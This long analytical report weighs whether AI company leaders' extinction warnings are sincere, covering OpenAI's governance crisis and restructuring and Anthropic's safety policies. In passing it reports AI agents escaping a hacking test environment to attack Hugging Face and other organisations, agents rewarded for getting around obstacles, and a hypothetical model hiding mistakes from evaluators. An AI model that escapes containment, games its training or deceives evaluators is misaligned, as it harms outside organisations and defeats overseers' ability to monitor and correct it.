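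Altman published two blog posts about the dangers of superhuman machine intelligence in early 2015, months before OpenAI existed. *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* reproduces them in full. He argued that a superhuman machine could kill people without hating them, because most goals could lead it to use resources that humans are using. He compared this to people washing bacteria off their hands without wishing them ill. He wanted a new government agency to monitor the field. Past a certain point, the agency might require developers to work only on computers cut off from any network and to have a human approve each round of self-improvement. He thanked several people for reading his drafts, "especially Dario" (Amodei).

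Two of the men who signed the 2023 extinction statement had been discussing the danger in 2015, so it is unlikely that they invented the fear for use in 2023.

Emails from the same year are more ambiguous. *OpenAI Email Archives* collects these emails, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. In a May 2015 message, Altman doubted that anyone could stop AI and proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, the researchers would get "startup-like compensation", and the project would "aggressively support all regulation". Altman wrote this privately, so he was not performing for the public.

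But he was writing to Musk, who had called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" the year before and was rich enough to fund the project. Musk has since said that OpenAI exists because he thought Google co-founder Larry Page was not taking AI safety seriously enough. Fear of AI therefore helped raise money for OpenAI before it had a product. That doesn't make the fear false, but the phrase "before there was money at stake" is only partly true of the emails, and truer of the blog posts.

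According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Krueger told the Canadian committee that the idea of extinction as a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", because the concern is decades old and predates OpenAI and Anthropic. He is right that the companies didn't invent the idea, but executives could still use it for publicity. Krueger is also defending a statement he started. His account of the executives is unflattering. He thinks they are desperate, a few years from building something that scares them, and hoping that something will defuse the race. He also thinks that some want to make "tons of money" and that a few would like AI to replace humanity.

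### The silence of richer companies

In December 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely made a different argument for sincerity in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in Obsolete. He reasoned that if talk of extinction served the technology industry, it should come most from the people with the most to gain from AI. Nvidia's market value had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, yet its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a reporter that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Nadella said he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence arriving, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Of the leaders of the biggest technology companies, Lovely found only Musk saying outright that AI might end humanity.

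Zuckerberg seems to have regarded such talk as a threat to business. Lovely cites a book by the reporter Cade Metz, which says Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg feared lawmakers would come to think companies like Facebook were going to do harm.

This argument is strong against the idea of a conspiracy of big technology companies, but weaker against the charge that OpenAI and Anthropic gain from alarm. In 2023 Microsoft and Amazon already had customers, capital and famous names, so a frightening story could only attract regulators. A young laboratory still had to persuade investors and engineers that its work mattered more than Google's. The same warning might hurt a large company and help a new one, in which case the large companies' silence is little evidence of the new companies' motives.

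The Future of Life Institute compiled company leaders' statements up to late 2025 and found that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discussed extreme risks in interviews, while Google's own leaders did not. At a 2025 summit in Paris, Pichai said the biggest risk "could be missing out". DeepMind had belonged to Google for a decade by then and did not depend on outside investors, so Hassabis had less need to tell an alarming story than Altman or Amodei did, but he kept telling it.

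### When the tone changed

Altman's tone softened as OpenAI grew. In November 2023 he said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct". An essay he published in September 2024 did not mention extinction, and the only downside it specified was upheaval in the job market. In 2025 he wrote that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". That year he also told Congress that requiring government approval for models would be "disastrous", two years after proposing licences himself. Amodei changed less. His 14,000-word essay of October 2024 described how good a world with AI could be, partly to correct his reputation as a doomer, but he kept warning about biological weapons and lost jobs.

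Both sides can cite the founders' shift towards more optimistic language. If alarm sold products, the companies should have become more alarming as they had more to sell, and Obsolete makes roughly this point. But someone who believes that his work may kill everyone doesn't usually stop mentioning it because his company is doing well. Lovely thinks investors, lawyers and above all the fear of regulation caused the shift, though he allows that the founders may also have changed their minds.

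In 2026 the warnings returned, from companies far richer than they had been in 2023. In "An Alien Mind", an essay published on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The warnings had faded as the companies grew and returned as they grew further, so money alone can't explain the pattern. New evidence, such as the Hugging Face breach that summer, is a more likely cause.

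Pachocki's essay is better evidence of belief than the 2023 statement, because he was describing his own company's current work rather than a distant possibility, and he wrote a sentence that critics could use against the company. But the timing made the essay less awkward for OpenAI. Three days earlier the company had released GPT-6 Astra as a "generational leap", and on the day of the essay it announced that it had built an automated research intern, so a reader could have taken the essay as a warning or as part of the launch.

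### An example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows why some warnings should count for so little. Imagine an executive who is either sincere, meaning that she believes AI could cause extinction, or strategic, meaning that she doesn't and finds the warning useful. The rule is:

odds of sincerity afterwards = odds before × (chance of the act if sincere ÷ chance of the act if strategic)

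As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an executive is equally likely to be sincere or strategic when she warns about AI. Suppose also that 90% of sincere executives would sign a short statement about extinction, and that 75% of strategic ones would too, because signing requires no sacrifice and makes them look responsible. Dividing 90 by 75 gives 1.2, so her signature raises the odds that she is sincere from 1:1 to only 1.2:1, or from a probability of 50% to about 55%.

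Suppose she has a finished model that would earn a fortune, and she holds it back for six months because her safety team is uneasy. Perhaps 30% of sincere executives would do this and 2% of strategic ones. The table shows what an observer who already knows she signed the statement should conclude from this and from two other possibilities.

| What she does after signing | Chance if sincere | Chance if strategic | Ratio | Probability she is sincere |
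| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holds back a profitable model for six months | 30% | 2% | 15 | 95% |
| Announces a delay that may have cost her nothing | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 64% |
| Never holds anything back | 70% | 98% | 0.71 | 46% |

Nearly all the evidence that executives mean their warnings comes from the sacrifices their companies make, but only if outsiders can see that those were sacrifices. Anthropic's six-week training delay therefore belongs somewhere between the top two rows of the table.

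People tend to misread the bottom row. Failing to make a sacrifice barely counts against the executive's sincerity, because 70% of sincere executives in the example wouldn't make it either. Critics who say that nobody who believed the warnings would keep building are assuming that this figure is close to zero. Many worried researchers have stayed at these companies, which suggests that it is higher.

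An executive who signed one statement for strategic reasons has the same reasons to sign the next nine, so the tenth signature adds almost no evidence of sincerity. Ten signatures, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would raise the probability that the executive is sincere from 50% to about 86% only if they were independent.

The warning of existential risk in Anthropic's share prospectus is weak evidence of sincerity, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a company that didn't mean it would have had the same legal reasons to include it. The warning also seems to do Anthropic little financial harm. It can't be deterring many investors if they will pay more than $2 trillion for a company that has just told them its technology might end humanity.

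### Believing and benefiting at once

People can be sincere and strategic at the same time. Douglas Rushkoff, a media theorist, called the 2023 statement "a form of bluffing". He then told PopSci of the signatories, "They mean well. Most of them."

Altman's early writings show how a belief in AI's dangers can fit with self-interest. In 2015, he wrote in a blog post that good regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". In June that year, he suggested to Musk that five people should govern the new project, including the two of them. Where it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world, "the 5 of us would decide". He apparently believed both that superhuman AI might destroy humanity and that he should be one of the five. He had more reason to be suspicious of the second belief, because it was far more convenient for him and the good arguments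 for the danger had nothing to do with him.

Executives' self-deception is probably mostly about whether their own companies make AI less dangerous, rather than whether AI is dangerous at all. One commenter on the *OpenAI Email Archives* wrote that people like Musk and Altman "aren't lying, they're just confused", in a way that suits them. Musk is perhaps the clearest case. He has warned about extinction since 2014, including when he gained nothing by it, and in 2024 he put the chance of AI going bad at 10% to 20%. He also started xAI, which according to the Future of Life Institute published nothing of its own about extreme risks.

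Self-deception makes sincerity harder to test, because a self-deceived executive passes most of the usual tests. He says the same things in private as in public, and may even give up money. Suppose a safety team reports that the next model hides its mistakes from evaluators and that a fix will take four months. A cynic asks whether anyone outside is likely to notice. A self-deceived executive is horrified, but he concludes that it is now even more important for his company to stay ahead, since a rival might not have looked for the problem, and he reluctantly ships the model without the fix.

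Records of such meetings would expose the cynic, which makes the emails from Musk's lawsuit very useful. It matters that the public saw them only because two founders fell out. Such records may not be enough to expose an executive who has deceived himself, but he could say in advance, with numbers, what finding would make him stop, so that outsiders could check whether he did. If he concludes from every new discovery, good or bad, that his company must keep building, he isn't basing that conclusion on the evidence. He could also give somebody else the power to stop him. A person who thinks he is the safest one to be in charge will find that much harder than giving away money, and a chief executive who did it would show that he feared the technology more than he trusted himself.

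## OpenAI's charter, board crisis and restructuring

In June 2023 Sam Altman told a Bloomberg conference that people should not trust any one person with AI, including him, and that the OpenAI board's power to fire him was important. The board fired him five months later, and he had his job back within five days. OpenAI's founders had given its mission unusually strong legal control over the business, so the board's attempt to use that control is probably the best available evidence on whether a mission can bind a company.

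### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. A nonprofit has no owners and can't distribute profits, so OpenAI relied mostly on donations. Elon Musk contributed $38 million in the early years, according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Training large models soon required far more money than donors would give.

In March 2019 the directors created a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money. Investors and employees would share the profits up to a limit, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times what they had put in, and later investors would get lower multiples.

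| This investor's share of profits before the cap | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 million | $50 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |

The cap did not restrain ordinary profit-seeking, since an investor could make 99 times their money without reaching it. It mattered only if OpenAI built AGI and the proceeds were enormous, in which case the nonprofit would receive most of them. Even that protection may have been temporary. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had arranged for the cap to rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would reach about 620 times after ten years, and the nonprofit would receive nothing in any row of the table.

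The nonprofit's board had the final say over the company. Most directors had to be independent, with no stake in the company, and only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The board also decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only technology developed before that point. OpenAI warned investors that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

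### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members (Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) dismissed Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two members were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who resigned that day. Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI and learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

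The directors gave almost no details over the weekend. Satya Nadella offered Altman and Brockman jobs at Microsoft, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair.

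Formally, almost nobody could overrule the board. The directors chose their own successors, so no shareholder could vote them out. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it operated, could sue directors for neglecting the charity's purpose. But a lawsuit would have taken months, and choosing a chief executive was clearly the board's job.

The staff and Microsoft had no vote, but they could leave the board with nothing to govern. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers and already had a licence to its technology, so by hiring the staff it could have rebuilt most of OpenAI in-house. According to the New York Times, Toner told colleagues that letting the company collapse could be consistent with the mission. This was a defensible reading of the Charter, but it assumed that a collapse would stop the work, when the same people would probably have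 continued it at Microsoft without a nonprofit overseeing them.

Many staff were loyal to Altman, and the board had given them no reason to change their minds. They also had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Fear of losing that money would have led many of the same people to sign the letter calling for his return, so the revolt doesn't show how much moral authority Altman had.

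The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board, concluded that a breakdown in trust caused it. The firm found that concern about safety or the pace of development was not the cause, though people often describe the dismissal as a fight over safety. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board, including his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and had misinformed it about the company's safety processes. Both accounts can be true, because a board that can't rely on what its chief executive tells it can't oversee safety, even if no particular danger led to the vote.

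The board kept its legal power to fire the chief executive, but that power is weaker than it was before anyone tried to use it, because any later director who considers using it knows what happened to Toner and McCauley.

### A fifth of the computers

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI set up a team under Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured up to then.

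In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team never got close to that amount and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. The pledge also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's total grew fivefold, the team's share would fall from a fifth to 4%.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned that May, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had struggled for computing power. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed in August. Mira Murati left OpenAI in September. Altman, Sutskever and Murati had all signed the extinction statement in 2023 as OpenAI's chief executive, chief scientist and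 chief technology officer. Only Altman was still at the company at the end of 2024.

In May 2024, just after Sutskever and Leike resigned, Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened to take back shares that departing employees had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. Altman said he had not known about the threat and was embarrassed by it, and OpenAI dropped it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. His refusal is a good example of a costly signal, though it was better evidence of his own motives than of OpenAI's.

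The computing pledge is OpenAI's clearest broken promise because it specified an amount. OpenAI had a reason to break it even without pressure from investors, since processors were scarce and any it gave to long-term safety research couldn't be used for its next product.

### Who owns OpenAI now

According to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the investment into debt unless the company became a more conventional one without profit caps. That December, OpenAI proposed a structure in which its nonprofit would give up control. It dropped this part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

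After the restructuring, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owned 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47% or so. The Foundation still controls the company because it alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, which a shareholder with 26% could not normally do. Gioino confuses ownership with control when he writes that the nonprofit "ceded 74% control".

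The two attorneys general also secured other terms before they agreed not to oppose the plan:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and disregard what shareholders stand to gain or lose.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can order the company to hold back a model, even one that its own risk thresholds would let it release.
- The company must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

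These terms bind the directors much more tightly than ordinary public benefit corporation law does. Humanity can't sue OpenAI for breaking its promises, but two elected officials could bargain on the public's behalf because OpenAI's assets belonged to a charity. In this case the mission constrained the company because outsiders had the legal power to enforce it.

In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) called the restructured company's governance the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. He may be right, but when the restructuring closed, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly supervising themselves. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee.

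The other weakness is financial. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, and it plans to spend an initial $25 billion on curing diseases and on protecting society from AI's risks. Taylor points out that the stake grows as the company succeeds. But a delay that took 1% off the company's value would cost the Foundation $1.3 billion on paper. Its directors would have to weigh that loss against their duty to order the delay, though the money at stake would go to charity.

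The restructuring removed the caps, so the investor in the table would now keep the whole $3 billion. The Foundation owns about a quarter of the company, which gives it a share of any gains from the first dollar, and it gets more shares if the valuation reaches a set milestone. This arrangement is better for the Foundation if OpenAI becomes an ordinary success. It is probably worse if AGI produces the enormous wealth that the caps were meant to redistribute, which is the outcome OpenAI says it is working towards.

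DeepMind's founders sought a similar arrangement but failed to get it. Google promised them an ethics board when it bought the laboratory in 2014, but never named the board's members. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the founders had spent years negotiating for a legal structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that a single company should not control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year, and in 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. The founders may have been as sincere as anyone at OpenAI, but Google owned all of DeepMind. No charity's assets were involved, so no attorney general could bargain on the founders' behalf. Their only remaining option was to resign, and Hassabis chose to stay.

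### The missing word

American nonprofits must describe their mission in a yearly tax return, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether they still qualify for tax exemption. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, noticed that the mission described in OpenAI's return for 2024 no longer included the word "safely". He concluded that the company was putting profits ahead of product safety, and that its boards would be hard to hold accountable for safety if the mission didn't mention it.

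*The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the texts year by year and finds that OpenAI added "safely" only in 2022. The texts Gioino reproduces also contradict her statement that the word was in every filing before the 2024 return. The versions before 2022 did all mention "safe AI technology", however, so the 2024 return was the first with no reference to safety. It reduced the mission to ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

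OpenAI says it changed the wording to serve the same goal, and it still discusses safety when it describes the mission on its website. The new sentence also closely follows the 2018 Charter, so the change partly brought the tax return into line with language OpenAI had used for years. The removal of "safely" is therefore weaker evidence that OpenAI's goal changed than Ebrahim suggests.

Another deletion seems more revealing. Every tax return from 2016 to 2023 described OpenAI as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI removed those words while it was promising investors a structure without profit caps, so the deletion made the filing more accurate.

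Ebrahim's point about accountability is harder to answer. The attorneys general required the company's directors to put the mission first on safety questions, but a director could argue that almost anything benefits humanity, including releasing a model early. The safety committee's power to hold back a model is more useful because nobody has to interpret the mission to tell whether the company obeyed the committee.

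### What Musk's lawsuit decided

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business. He told the jury that "it's not OK to steal a charity". He wanted $150 billion paid to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that it had never promised to stay a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was suing because he had failed to get control of it.

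After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person advisory jury in Oakland took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. On 18 May 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, along with a related claim against Microsoft. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The court did not decide the merits, so the case doesn't prove either that OpenAI kept faith with its mission or that it committed theft, as Musk alleges.

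The testimony was more informative than the verdict. Brockman said that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Altman said that the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. He was talking about Musk's wish for more control, but the same concern applies equally to Altman himself, whom the board tried and failed to remove as chief executive.

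### Warnings before the 2026 breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. OpenAI conceded in an August report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a team had seen agents going online without permission about a month before a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June. The staff on call that day decided to let the test continue. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in ways the company hadn't intended.

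In September the New York Times reported that top executives had received warnings too. Two employees emailed them months before the breach to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), Business Standard's partial republication of the story. The executives replied that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no new safeguards.

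OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company took every safety report seriously and had channels for raising concerns, but needed to improve faster, according to 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said that staff were raising security concerns before ChatGPT launched in 2022.

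Any large company receives warnings that turn out to be wrong, and it is easy to pick out the right ones afterwards. Nor was the problem unique to OpenAI, since Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models attacked outside systems during tests. But the executives' answer is still damaging, because they told the two employees that there was a schedule, apparently without saying that they were mistaken. OpenAI had worried in its Charter about a race that left no time for safety precautions, and this answer is roughly what one would expect to hear inside a company in such a race.

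After the breach, OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks, as Miranda (2026) reported in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*, and delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra until September. At the end of September it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). These delays probably hurt OpenAI somewhat. But its agents had just broken into other companies' systems and state attorneys general were investigating, so a company that cared only about its reputation might have done the same.

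OpenAI also put off selling shares to the public. It had filed confidentially for an offering in June, but in September Altman said it would not happen in 2026. "Given everything happening with safety", he said, this would be "an ill-advised moment" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). He added that he was happy to do the safety work as a private company (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). Staying private spares a company some pressure from shareholders. But it is unclear how much OpenAI gave up, because a company under investigation might have struggled to get a good price anyway.

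### Letting outsiders in

On 12 September Altman promised to match Anthropic by giving independent evaluators employee-like access. About three weeks later OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on investigating the Hugging Face breach, and both said managers blamed their firings on their contacts with outside safety groups.

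According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said that all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email, which she had once needed access to for her work. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the evidence against the three. The three wrote to the Foundation's safety committee, among others. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

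In November OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

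The programme gives outsiders more than they had before, and Altman may still keep his promise. But one of the four, Apollo Research, must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't pre-approved. If an employee wanted to tell Apollo that executives had ignored a warning, those executives might learn of the conversation beforehand.

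## Anthropic's safety identity and its place in the race

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI almost three years before its board crisis. Among them were Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, who had run safety and policy. Anthropic's reputation depends on safety more than any rival's does, so its record is the best test of whether a frontier developer can earn moral authority.

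Anthropic's first sacrifice for safety may have been its largest. The company trained an early version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and by the time Claude went on sale in March 2023, ChatGPT was the product most people associated with AI. But nobody at Anthropic could have known how much it was giving up by waiting, which makes the decision weaker evidence of its motives.

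### Did Anthropic promise not to lead?

In its 2023 statement of strategy, Anthropic said it kept some research private because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Some people who dealt with the company thought it had promised more. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, said he had understood from Amodei that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. The disagreement became public in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it beat GPT-4 on most standard tests.

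Anthropic never published such a promise, and Amodei may have described an intention that his listeners took for a commitment. But TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that Anthropic had predicted in a fundraising document that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. It is hard to see how a company could act on that prediction and also stay behind the frontier.

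Anthropic is not holding back from the race now. In September 2026 Karpf described it as winning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's share filing as saying that recursive self-improvement is its core business plan and that it will lose to rivals if the plan fails. Amodei wants a law limiting the speed of the same process. The two positions are compatible if the limit binds everyone, but they largely undermine the idea that Anthropic would let others go first.

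### If a model is dangerous, then stop

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. Under the policy's if-then commitments, if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to stop.

If tests showed that a new model could give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need ASL-3 safeguards. These included classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers) and better protection against theft of the model. The design was attractive because the company decided on the safeguards before it knew how profitable the model would be.

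The policy worked fairly well at ASL-3. Anthropic (2026) says it developed better classifiers to meet the standard and switched on the safeguards in May 2025. The policy mostly left ASL-4 and above undefined, and Anthropic hoped to work out the details later.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, compare the two versions for GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI. The table gives the main differences they found.

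| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping | Anthropic would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable | No such commitment |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Anthropic had to have them | Anthropic must keep them whatever its rivals do |
| Security against theft by hostile states | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
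| AI that automates AI research | The next threshold was a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job, and Anthropic then had to explain how it had made the risks acceptable | One higher threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, with no duty to give that explanation |
| Future plans | Two levels of safeguards beyond current capabilities | One level, plus a public "roadmap" of safety goals that don't bind the company |
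| Reporting | Documents about individual models | Also a Risk Report on overall danger every three to six months |

Anthropic also kept an officer responsible for the policy, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its procedures. It added a promise to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguards if the cost is similar.

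### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it finished. Second, governments had moved slowly, so the thresholds had not led to rules for everyone. Third, one company probably couldn't meet the highest standards alone. The research organisation RAND considered its top level of security, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, "currently not possible".

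Williams and Freund add a less flattering reason, which is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. This is a good argument against the old policy, but it also means that a company with an unusually strong safety culture didn't fully trust itself to apply its own rule.

The two researchers disliked the update at first, mainly because losing the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They later became more positive. They think Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use an escape clause, or drop it openly and explain why, and that the last option was the most honest. They still think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases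 very capable models.

Anthropic's defenders can argue that this didn't break a promise, because that escape clause let the company lower its safeguards if competitors weren't using similar ones. But the clause was far narrower in 2023, when it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy extended it to any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic had therefore weakened the promise in a footnote before removing it, and according to Williams and Freund, it never corrected the many people who thought the promise was binding.

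The charge therefore seems mostly fair. Anthropic announced the change publicly and didn't release a model in violation of the rule. But the commitment was meant to bind the company when stopping could cost it an enormous amount of money, and Anthropic rewrote the policy because it expected that situation to arise. If it restored the commitment, people would have less reason to believe it.

The Risk Reports have at least given outsiders claims they can dispute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of the first report and concluded in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the danger from AI automating research was very low. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers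 that it had not noticed, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic probably would have worded both more gently if it only wanted to look good.

But Anthropic still decides how to act on these reports. The contents page of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, six months after version 3.0. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

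### Money from the Gulf

In July 2025 WIRED published parts of a leaked message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't thrilled about it. But he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without that money Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

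A year earlier Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds, CNBC reported. Amodei had also argued that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI. In the message he tried to distinguish taking money from handing over technology. He still opposed building large data centres for training in the Gulf, and he wanted investors who would get a return but no influence.

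This line is defensible, since a passive shareholder in Doha can't steal a model. But a company that expects to need more money next year has a reason to keep its investors happy, even if they have no votes. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, joined a larger one in February 2026. Anthropic can't easily undo these sales.

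Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had failed to stop the industry from turning to the Gulf and was now stuck with the result. Anthropic used much the same reasoning for version 3.0 of its safety policy. In both cases it said it would prefer everyone to hold back, found that others wouldn't, and decided that it would lose its place at the front if it held back alone. The argument may be right each time, but a company that accepts it can justify giving up almost any principle its rivals don't share.

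### Who can overrule the founders

Anthropic has given outsiders some power over the company through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in it. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a share filing dated 26 October, describes how the trust shares power with founders and investors.

- The trust holds a single Class T share, with which it elects and removes four of the seven directors.
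- A company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share. It carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the other three directors.
- The public can buy Class A shares, which split the remaining 49.9%.
- Amazon, Google and other business partners hold Class N shares, which normally have no vote.

Ordinary investors therefore can't outvote the founders on anything. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders can't agree, their share follows the public vote. That share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

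The trust's majority is not fully secure. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) reports that a committee of the board can refuse the trust's choice for one of its four seats and let employees vote on that seat instead. The trust is then guaranteed only three seats, as many as the founders elect. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

In October one of the trust's board seats was also empty, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three others: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the chief executive broke ties under the company's rules before the listing. So if the board had split evenly over whether to slow down, Dario Amodei would have decided. The trust could fix this by filling the seat.

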